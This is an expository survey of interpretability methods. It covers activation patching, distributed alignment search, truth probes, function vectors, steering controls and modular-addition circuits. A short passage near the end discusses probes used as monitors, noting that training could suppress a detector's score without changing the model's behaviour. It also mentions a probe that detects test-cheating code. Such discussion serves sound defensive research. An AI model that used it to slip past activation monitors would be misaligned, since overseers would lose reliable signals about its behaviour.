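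The two groups' measurements agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4% in the MLP. The layer's attention output alone gave 48%, but no single head gave more than about 0%, so the heads seem to carry the signal jointly. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also co-authored Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The remaining dispute was about how to describe an effect that appears only under the edit, and there was no general way to measure how much of an effect appears only then.

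### Whole-state patching as a reference

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use whole-state patching to measure the network's own effect. Nothing about this edit is learned, so its effect is the one the network itself produces through the patched site.

Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To first order, ignoring curvature, patching the whole state changes the output by wᵀΔ, and patching along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ). If several perpendicular directions span the space, their effects add up to wᵀΔ.

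Suppose the output is linear in a two-number state, with weights w = (3, −2), and patching the whole state changes it by Δ = (1, 1). The output then changes by 3 − 2 = 1. Patching only the first number changes the output by 3, and patching only the second changes it by −2. Patching part of the state can have a larger effect than patching all of it only if the rest of the patch moves the output in the opposite direction. Patching along a single direction can increase the output by at most ½(wᵀΔ + |w||Δ|), which is ½(1 + √26) ≈ 3.05 here. The direction that achieves this bisects the angle between w and Δ.

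The network need not contain an opposing mechanism. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Whole-state patching then gives 1, and so does patching the first number, the only one the input changes. Patching the direction halfway between Δ and w gives 1.207, because it also moves the second number by 0.354. The perpendicular direction gives −0.207, because it moves the second number by the same amount the other way. If w is (0, 1) instead, whole-state patching gives 0 and the halfway direction gives 0.5. This is the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues describe. It is an extreme case, but the halfway direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching whenever w and Δ point in different directions.

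If all pairs share one w and the angle between w and the average Δ is θ, the largest possible effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole-state effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured θ at the final activation on tasks with two possible answers and found a median of 79.7°. At that angle, the largest possible effect is about 3.3 times the whole-state effect.

### The training objective selects the excess

DAS usually trains a direction with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, until that answer is almost certain. The loss can keep falling even after the direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, so DAS tends to move towards directions with the largest possible effect.

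Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They edited the final activation, where whole-state patching is equivalent to replacing the whole input. DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. They then changed only the objective, replacing cross-entropy with squared error relative to the whole-state effect. Starting from the same directions, DAS now produced effects that were a median of 3.0% away from that target. This is strong evidence that most of the excess effect comes from the objective.

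The excess persists on new data. On test prompts from RAVEL, a dataset of facts about entities such as cities, DAS exceeded the whole-state effect in 223 of the 224 cases where the researchers had found that a single direction could exceed it.

The excess also appears in earlier layers. One of their sentiment examples uses a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a review containing "I cherished it". At the verb in layer 10, patching the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 of the full effect of changing the review, while patching only the DAS direction moved it by 0.86. When the researchers froze all later attention weights at their values from the unedited run, the DAS effect fell to the same 0.09.

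The edit worked mainly by making the last word attend more to the verb. A head's attention to a position depends on a weighted sum of the activation there. If the natural change from a positive to a negative verb lies along directions that hardly affect this sum, patching the whole state barely changes the attention. A learned direction can combine the natural change with a direction that does affect the sum, just as the misleading MLP direction combines c and d.

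In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the full effect. Freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total whole-state effect.

Patching along a single direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, even when the direction isn't trained. Outside the indirect-object task, patching along the difference between class averages gave 0.88 times the total effect of patching the whole state, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between these two gave 2.11 times. DAS finds such combinations because its objective rewards them.

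### Published scores and a check for new ones

CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, ranks methods by how strongly their edits change the model's answer. DAS came first, with a median score 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz reproduced the benchmark's results in six models and found that DAS's entire lead came from scoring higher than whole-state patching at the same sites, not from finding better sites.

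They also found that the released code swapped the positions of the base and source words, which mattered in 19 tasks. With this fixed, probes and differences of averages scored close to whole-state patching, while DAS stayed above it in all 19. CausalGym already had a control that subtracts the score on a task with arbitrary labels. After that subtraction, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

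A published sentiment result turned out to be weaker evidence of an excess. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a DAS direction scored 109.8% in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, at a site where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. A re-run with their code gave 114.7%, but the interval of 85.0% to 137.4% includes 100%. Only one of the seven models, the 410-million-parameter Pythia, appeared to show a clear excess, with a score of 198.8%, and even that depended on how the interval was calculated to account for the small number of runs.

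For future work, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check with three steps:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site, with an interval. Since a site may matter only in combination with another, also patch it together with one other part of the sentence at that layer, and use the larger contribution.

2. Report the learned effect divided by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected.

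3. If the learned direction has an effect but the whole state does not, don't treat the edit as evidence that the network uses the site.

In each case, they recommend repeating the edit with attention frozen. The check needs at most five runs per test pair and no gradients.

The check compares only the sizes of effects, so a misleading direction can pass it. In the three-unit network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as whole-state patching. A good direction can also have a larger effect than whole-state patching, as the residual-stream direction for name position does (140.7% against 123.6%). If two features at a site cancel, whole-state patching has zero effect even though the network computes both. The check is most useful for rejecting the claim that a direction with a larger effect locates a variable better.

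### Edits outside the normal range

A dormant pathway is one example of a wider problem. An edit can produce an activation unlike any that arises from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this is almost unavoidable when researchers swap individual coordinates. Suppose all natural activations lie in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. With enough pairs, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured edited activations from three common methods, including a version of DAS. For all three, the edited activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differed from one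 another.

Some of these differences are harmless because the next matrix maps the unusual part to zero, leaving its output unchanged. Others can produce the expected answer through an abnormal mechanism. In their example, a network answers "A" when the total output of three units is positive, and each unit outputs zero unless its weighted sum is positive. Activations of class A turn on the first or second unit and never the third. The researchers add the average difference between the classes to an activation of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0), and get (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The answer changes to "A", but only the third unit is on. The answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the edit reproduced the normal mechanism.

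Such an edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with another input that normally produces a third answer, "C", when it exceeds 1. After the edit, a value of 0.75 is enough to produce "C". If all the test prompts have lower values, the edit will appear to have no side effects.

To keep edited activations closer to natural ones, they add a penalty to DAS for the distance between the edited activation and the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced this divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a simulated task, training on a version of this penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes outside the training set.

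Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence does not rule out a hidden pathway. The sentiment results support this, because an interchange along one direction can redirect attention even though it never moves an activation by more than the natural difference between the two runs.

### What a linear map buys, and what it assumes

DAS can find misleading directions even though its edits are linear. It rotates the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. The theory behind it, called causal abstraction, would allow any reversible function in place of the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

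- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because a sufficiently flexible map can act as a look-up table. Each input produces a different activation, so the map can encode whatever the algorithm would have computed from that input. After the swap, the map can send the mixed coordinates to any activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

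Their experiments show this can happen in practice. On the indirect-object task, nonlinear maps reached an interchange accuracy of about 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map was almost perfect at every stage of training, while a linear map improved only as the model learned the task.

A rotation treats every activation the same way, so it cannot store a separate answer for each combination of inputs. This makes a high score harder to get from an untrained network. But DAS assumes that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace. If the network does not, DAS can give a low score for a variable the network relies on. In some of the permutation networks, for example, a linear probe could read the order of the objects but not its parity.

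A more flexible tool can more easily learn the task itself, as with the probes that Hewitt and Liang studied. Restricting DAS to linear maps reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map's interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

Testing on prompts with names that were absent from training helps with one part of the problem. The nonlinear maps failed this test, as look-up tables would. But an inflated linear direction can pass it, because the shift it adds also works for new names.

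## Truth probes and task directions: reading without steering, and steering without reading

A linear probe on a language model's activations can separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly, yet deleting the probe's direction changes fewer than one in five of the model's true-or-false answers. Other directions make a model translate words or form plurals, even though converting them into words gives gibberish. Researchers can easily conclude too much from either mismatch, or from an edit that fails.

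### Which features a truth probe uses

In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues introduced a probe for whether a factual statement is true. They used both affirmative and negated statements to separate truth from the presence of a "not". A regression predicts the activations from two labels (true or false, affirmative or negated), and the probe keeps the direction associated with truth. Because the regression predicts activations from labels, this direction is what Haufe and colleagues call a pattern rather than a filter.

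In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied this probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly, then had it reply "True" or "False" to each statement. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last prompt token in layer 20.

They then used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features to find out what the probe reads. The SAE approximates the activation as Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active the feature is. If w is the probe's direction, its reading is roughly Σ fᵢ(wᵀdᵢ). They ranked the features in two ways:

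- Alignment with the probe is |wᵀdᵢ|, the amount by which one unit of the feature changes the reading.
- Output sensitivity is the average size of ∂M/∂fᵢ, where M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False".

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would give fewer than one. To ablate a group of features, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted each feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, let the model continue, and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 to 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

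The gap was smaller in a stricter test. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. The effect peaked at 31% when they ablated 96 shared features and fell to 10% when they ablated all 126.

They compared several ways of choosing 16 features:

| Removed at layer 20 | Answers that flip | Change in the probe's reading |
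|---|---|---|
| Whole truth direction | 18.1% | 100% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the reading | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| 16 features with the highest output sensitivity | 5.4% | 6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The probe's weights alone are evidently a poor guide to which features drive the answer, but the second row shows that the probe can still help find them. The features in that row were chosen by their contribution to the probe's reading, which is alignment multiplied by activity. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the reading, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5. Intervening on the features chosen this way flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction.

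An ablation could also flip answers by making the model's output incoherent, so Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False", and it always did. The amount removed doesn't explain the differences either, because the most aligned features made up 13.9% of the activation's length and the shared ones only 5.7%.

A general shift towards one answer would also pass the coherence check, and seems to explain some of the flips. Before the ablation, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of those answers to "False" and only 4 of the other 90 to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this one-sidedness as a sign that the features are causal, but random flips would also have gone mostly from "True" to "False", because most answers were "True" to begin with. The features seem to promote the word "True" more directly, since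 if the model had used them to judge whether a statement was true and then said the opposite, weakening the evidence of truth should have produced more "True" answers.

The question of which features a probe relies on may have no definite answer. Tiwari and colleagues also trained ordinary logistic-regression probes with different penalties on large weights. All reached at least 98% training accuracy, but the 30 most important features under the strongest penalty and the 30 under no penalty had an overlap of only 0.07, where 1 means identical lists.

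The SAE also has to preserve what the probe reads. For another probe, which detects code that cheats on its tests, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the reading. Removing SAE features barely affected the original probe, so Tiwari and colleagues did not draw causal conclusions from those ablations.

The model kept 82% of its answers after the whole truth direction was deleted. This doesn't show that it can answer without a representation of truth, because nobody refitted a probe after the deletion to check whether other directions still represented it.

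### Directions that make a model perform a task

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as giving the plural of a noun, without worked examples in the prompt. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computed these vectors by subtracting the average activation on 15 bare prompts from the average activation on 15 correct demonstrations. The study covers 12 tasks and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

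Nadaf added each vector to the stream at the last token of a new prompt, trying several layers and strengths and reporting the best result. Accuracy was 82% to 98% on past tenses and 85% to 100% on plurals, depending on the model. The vectors also usually worked on prompts with different wording. In the Llama base model, a vector for antonyms scored 73.8% on prompts with the original wording and 74.4% on prompts with other wordings.

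To see what the vectors contain, Nadaf applied the logit lens to them and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each. Even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy, the lists contained fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the tokens were correct answers to anything in the task, depending on the model.

The same vector works for France and for Japan, so it can't contain either capital. To see how it can still produce the right one, let x be 1 if the prompt mentions France and 0 otherwise, and let s be a switch that is normally 0. A later unit computes x + s − 1, sets negative results to zero, and raises the score for "Paris" by the result. With s at 0, the unit always outputs 0. Adding 1 to s makes its output equal to x, so the model answers "Paris" for France and not for Japan. The vector that does this points along s, and if the unembedding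 gives s no weight, projecting the vector onto the vocabulary reveals nothing about Paris.

Nadaf similarly concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers. The vectors usually work best when added at early layers, which supports this conclusion because the model often still has 20 or more layers in which to turn an instruction into an answer.

### What the logit lens missed

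The study's other main comparison is harder to interpret. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model (another table in the paper gives 14), steering worked but the logit lens did not recover the answer at any layer. On capitals in the Llama base model, steering reached 88.0%, while the right token was in the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts.

However, Nadaf applied the lens to runs without the vector. The 5.6% comes from the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own output, so it shows that the unsteered model was rarely about to write the expected token. This is to be expected if the model needed the vector to do the task. The scoring also differs, because steering counts as a success if the answer appears anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens is scored on the expected first token. When the task is to name a word's first letter, a match within three tokens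 can easily happen by accident.

Nadaf also trained a small nonlinear probe on the unsteered activations, together with a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. The probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it put the right letter in its top ten 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control. For the colours of objects, the probe scored 82% to 88%, but the control did at least as well because there are so few colours. In the other five cases, no decoder that Nadaf tried found the answer, although steering still worked.

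### Differences between Mistral, Llama and Gemma

When Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs, the results differed by model family. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for object colours raised the lens's top-ten accuracy from 1.2% to 91.8%. In the Llama base model, the vector for capitals left it at 7.8% or less, and in Gemma, the vectors for hard-to-read tasks barely changed it. Nadaf suggests that Mistral's vectors lead the model to write answers into the stream in a form the unembedding can read, while the vectors in Llama and Gemma redirect attention or switch MLP units on and off.

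That can't be the whole explanation. However the vector works, a model that is about to write "Paris" must have "Paris" at the top of the list after its last layer. If the steered readings include that layer, as the unsteered ones do, their maximum of 7.8% means that the right capital can't have been the next token on 88% of prompts. Llama may have written the capital a token or two later, or started it with a different token from the one used to score the lens readings. Some of the difference between families could then come from how the models format their answers.

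*Steerable but Not Decodable* lists three signals of a difference in mechanism in its abstract, but the two besides the lens are weak. In the patching experiments, average recovery was 0.28 and 0.30 for the two Llama models, 0.21 and 0.10 for the Gemma models, and 0.22 and 0.18 for the Mistral models. Mistral falls between the other two families, so these results don't set it apart. The other weak signal, a positive correlation between a vector's length and how well it transfers, appears in only one of the two Mistral models. Freezing attention, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did for sentiment, would test the proposed mechanism more directly. Nadaf names patching individual attention heads as the next step.

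### How to read a failed edit

If an edit changes nothing, the network may not use the variable there, or the edit may have been too weak, in the wrong direction or broken by a bug. Researchers can separate these explanations with a positive control, which applies the same kind of edit where it should work.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, ran such a control to test whether a probe that reads an answer partway through a model's written reasoning has found a decision. In their synthetic puzzle, Qwen3.5-4B considers several named candidates. Just before the model named a wrong one, a probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer scored 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. A probe that seems to read a decision may therefore be reading the next name. The pattern didn't hold when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice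 questions, where the final answer was easier to read than the next option.

To test for a causal effect, Han and colleagues pushed layer-20 activations by 0.4 times their length in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate. For the positive control, they applied this push at the answer slot, where the model is about to write its final answer, and it changed none of 400 answers.

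The edit did affect the network's output, changing the next token in 20 of 400 cases at other positions. But if an edit can't change an answer the model is about to write, we can't expect it to reveal an earlier decision. Han and colleagues had set this rule in advance, so they labelled the experiment "uninterpretable" and drew no causal conclusion either way.

They then tried an exploratory whole-state patch, replacing the model's layer-20 activation just before it named one candidate with the activation from just before it named another. The model now named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, but this doesn't show that it is independent of the edited state. Han and colleagues had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none, and later positions could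 still draw information from the original puzzle. The large effect on the next name is also nearly guaranteed, since the whole state contains whatever the model needs to write that name.

Failed probes also need positive controls. Han and colleagues added a vector for the correct answer to the activations and retrained the final-answer probe. Adding the vector at a tenth of full strength raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%, so the probe could have detected a signal of that size in that direction. It might still miss an answer that the network represents differently.

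### Errors that a probe could read but steering did not correct

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), a study of medical exam questions, passed the control, though the control was far from the behaviour being studied. Liu took questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly in at least six of ten attempts, and called its wrong answers to them "overthinking". A probe distinguished these errors from correct answers with up to 81.5% accuracy. Distinguishing them from other errors was harder. Accuracy was 71.6%, while always guessing the more common kind of error would have scored 66.7%.

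Liu tried 29 ways of steering with fixed linear directions, and none reliably improved the model's accuracy. Steering along the direction specific to each kind of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points on 1,273 test questions, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. In three conditions that Liu re-ran to inspect the responses, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but not reliably towards the correct option.

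For the positive control, Liu used the same code to steer the model towards refusing requests. On 50 borderline prompts, refusals rose from 4 to 9 at the best setting. Seven prompts produced more refusals under steering towards refusal than under steering away from it, and none produced fewer. The code therefore works, but a refusal can be settled at the first token, whereas a medical answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. The control also used later layers and larger edits. A closer control, steering towards truthful answers on a multiple-choice test, raised scores by 0.3 to 3.1 points, none statistically significant. So Liu's result rules out large gains from these edits, but it doesn't show that the model makes no use of what the probe reads.

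Timing may be part of the reason steering did not reliably help. Liu's probe reads the last token of a finished response, so most of the steering directions came from responses that already contained an answer, but Liu added them while the model was still working one out. At the end of the question, before any reasoning, a probe for overthinking scored 54.4%, close to chance, and directions taken from that point did not reliably help either.

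Liu also trained a small nonlinear network to shift the activations of overthinking errors towards the average activation of correct answers. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%, as the edits corrected 140 answers and spoiled 104 (p = 0.025). This suggests that fixed linear edits were part of the limitation. However, the unedited model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run, so this gain from one comparison needs repeating.

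### Tracing what makes a probe fire

Instead of editing along a probe's direction, researchers can work backwards from its reading to the parts of the network that produced it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, call their version of this Concept-Targeted Attribution. Earlier tracing methods explained why a model chose its next token. This one explains the probe's score θᵀh, where θ is the probe's direction, on a single prompt:

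1. Replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a model that reconstructs their outputs as sums of a few learned features. A feature that becomes active in one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and later ones.

2. Hold the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed at their values from this run. The paths between the features and the probe then become linear.

3. Calculate how much each feature adds to the score. Per unit of activity, this is Σₛ θᵀJₛdₛ, where dₛ is what the feature adds to the MLP output at layer s, and Jₛ is the fixed matrix that carries a change there to the probe's layer.

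4. Calculate the connections between features in the same way, then keep only the strongest features and connections.

The result lists the features behind the score and the earlier features that feed them, which neither a probe nor a steering experiment provides. It can also expose shortcuts. Palit and colleagues trained a toxicity probe for Gemma-2-2B on pairs of toxic and cleaned-up sentences, and much of its score came from two first-layer features that respond to insults and slurs. One feature behind their truth probe responds to place names, which are common in their dataset's false statements. The clearest marker of "reasoning" was a feature that responds to questions offering two options, such as "formal or casual". This feature appeared in the traces for 71 reasoning prompts and in none of those for simple recall.

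To validate the traces, they also traced the next token on each prompt, then removed features that appeared in only one trace or in both. For each removal, the table gives the probe's average score and the share of prompts on which the next token changed.

| Features removed | Gemma, toxicity | Gemma, truthfulness | Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 41.9 | 0.11 |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 (0%) | 29.8 (25%) | 0.11 (0%) |
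| Only in the next token's trace | 101.8 (100%) | 41.8 (100%) | 0.09 (100%) |
| In both traces | 36.5 (38%) | 2.9 (67%) | 0.08 (17%) |

In Gemma, the ablations confirm that the trace found features that affect the toxicity probe. The results for truthfulness are much less clear. Removing the probe's own features changed a quarter of the next tokens in Gemma and had almost no effect on the score in Llama.

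Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" depend on separate circuits. Their choice of features made this result likely in advance, because each exclusive group leaves out every feature that appears in both traces. Those shared features had the largest effect on both of Gemma's scores in the table. The next token may also have little to do with the concept. After a toxic quotation in a report, for instance, the next token may only continue the report.

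They also found that statistics of the traces, such as how concentrated the contributions are, predict the probe's accuracy at each layer (rank correlation 0.91). But when they held out a layer for testing, its neighbours could remain in the training data. From the middle of the network onwards, traces from adjacent layers are about 90% alike, so this test was easier than predicting accuracy for a new concept.

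The method leaves out anything the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Because it holds attention fixed, it can trace information that a head moved but can't explain why the head attended to that position. It also ends at the probe, so it doesn't identify which later components read the direction, if any do.

### Using a probe as a detector

A probe can warn that an answer may be wrong if its score correlates with wrong answers, whether or not the model itself uses the probe's direction. Liu trained such a probe on finished responses. The same information hadn't helped to correct errors, but setting aside the 40% of test questions with the lowest scores raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

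This defence is sound, but a detector's reliability then depends on whether the correlation holds where people use it. Liu's probe had an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out responses to training questions and 0.610 on the test set. Liu attributes the drop mainly to changes in how the model sampled its answers and in the proportion of correct ones. The probe still beat the best of five simple measures of uncertainty, which scored 0.569. But asking the model to state its confidence, which changes the prompt but needs no access to activations, scored 0.635.

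Even if a detector's AUROC is stable, the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common bad responses are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad responses and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If half of all responses are bad, about 95% of its alarms are correct, but if one in a thousand is bad, fewer than 2% are correct.

Knowing what a probe responds to helps predict where it will fail. If a truth probe relies partly on place names, its accuracy on geography is poor evidence of its accuracy on chemistry. Tracing can therefore help even when nobody plans to edit the model. Further training can also make a probe out of date, as Ravulapalli and Chadha found during reinforcement learning.

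A detector is especially vulnerable if developers train the model to keep its score low. In Gemma, removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity probe's trace cut the score by 60% without changing any next token. Training could make a similar change, lowering the detector's score without changing the model's behaviour.

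## Modular addition: what a fuller account contains and why readable features do not fix it

Researchers could not follow a computation from input to output in any of the cases so far. They have come much closer with small networks that add two numbers modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. A 12-hour clock works modulo 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Readable features aren't enough to explain how these networks compute, because two networks can store their inputs in the same readable form and then combine them differently.

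### Five circles and a trigonometric identity

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, memorised them, and only much later began to get the other pairs right, a delay known as grokking. From its weights, they worked out the following algorithm:

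1. The embedding matrix places each number a on several circles. On circle k, its point is (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc. The values of cos wc and sin wc are fixed weights, so this step is only a weighted sum.

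4. The network adds up the cosines from the five circles. They all equal 1 at the right answer and mostly disagree elsewhere.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. On circle 14, an answer that is 8 too high lies 14 × 8 = 112 steps past the correct answer on a circle of 113 steps, so the two are neighbors and the wrong answer gets a cosine of 0.998. On circle 35, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the correct one and gets −0.99. If all five circles had equal weight, the wrong answer would score about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the correct one.

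The weights fit this account closely. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the embedding matrix into waves, and only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size. Later parts of the network use five of them. The matrix that turns the MLP's 512 neurons into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies. The remainder's norm is less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

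The activations also fit this account. Along each of the ten directions, cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle explains at least 85% of the variance.

They then edited the network to test the account. Its loss before any edit was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and guessing uniformly would give 4.73.

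| Edit | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | rises by 3% |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activation | falls by 50% |
| Remove the ten directions | rises to 5.27 |
| Remove all frequencies except the five from the scores | falls by 70% |

Removing these ten directions is much more informative than deleting a direction found by a probe, as in Jiang's parity networks. These ten come from the weights applied to the activation, so another copy of the variable elsewhere in the MLP could hardly affect the answer. The network also performs slightly better when only these directions are kept.

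*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a scale from showing that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the computation, and places a successful probe near the bottom. The account of modular addition belongs near the top, although step 2 is weaker than the rest because the formulas for the neurons describe their outputs but don't explain how attention and a function that only sets negative numbers to zero can produce products of sines and cosines.

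Knowing the algorithm also gives a more useful measure of progress during training. Nanda and colleagues calculated the loss each checkpoint would have if it kept only the five frequencies that the finished network uses. This loss began to fall before the ordinary test loss did. The circuit mostly formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and test performance jumped only afterwards, while the network was losing its memorised answers. Because the calculation requires the finished network's frequencies, it can't be used to predict the jump, only to explain it afterwards.

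### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed every attention weight at the same value, so the heads could only add up information from the two inputs. Both networks learned to place numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they call the clock, and that the other used one they call the pizza. The clock multiplies the circular coordinates of a and b, while the pizza averages them.

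A linear probe on the embeddings would find the same circular coordinates in both networks. Editing the coordinates wouldn't distinguish the networks either. Replacing all the circular coordinates of 3 with those of 4 amounts to changing the input from 3 to 4, so any network that adds correctly should raise its answer by 1.

To see how averaging can work, take the midpoint between the points for a and b. Its coordinates are

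½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2),

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2).

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, and the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on the same line. Each midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on the difference between the inputs.

The network still has to double the angle. It can do so approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. Two neurons can compute an absolute value, one active for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. Subtracting the absolute value of the midpoint's second coordinate from that of its first gives roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b). Doing the same with axes rotated by 45° gives the matching sine. The output weights then work as in the clock, and the score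 for answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The clock's score has only the second factor. The extra factor is the same for every c, so on a circle it changes the margin but not which answer scores highest. It comes from the averaging, since any weighted sum of these coordinates that gives a and b the same weights contains cos(w(a − b)/2).

If the numbers 0 to 11 lie on a circle, with n at an angle of 30n degrees, then 1 is at (0.87, 0.5) and 3 is at (0, 1). To add them, the clock computes 0.87 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 and 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87, which is exactly the point for 4. The pizza starts from their midpoint, (0.43, 0.75). The difference of absolute values is 0.43 − 0.75 = −0.32, and the rotated version gives 0.61. The result, (−0.32, 0.61), is at an angle of 117°, and the nearest number is 4, at 120°.

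Other pairs that add up to 4 show the effect of the extra factor:

| Inputs | Midpoint's distance from the centre | Score for 4, pizza | Score for 4, clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 5 and 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pizza method fails on 5 and 11 because they are opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, which add up to 8. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite, so the network needs other circles to add those pairs correctly. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network's embeddings, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while the clock network got 100% with three.

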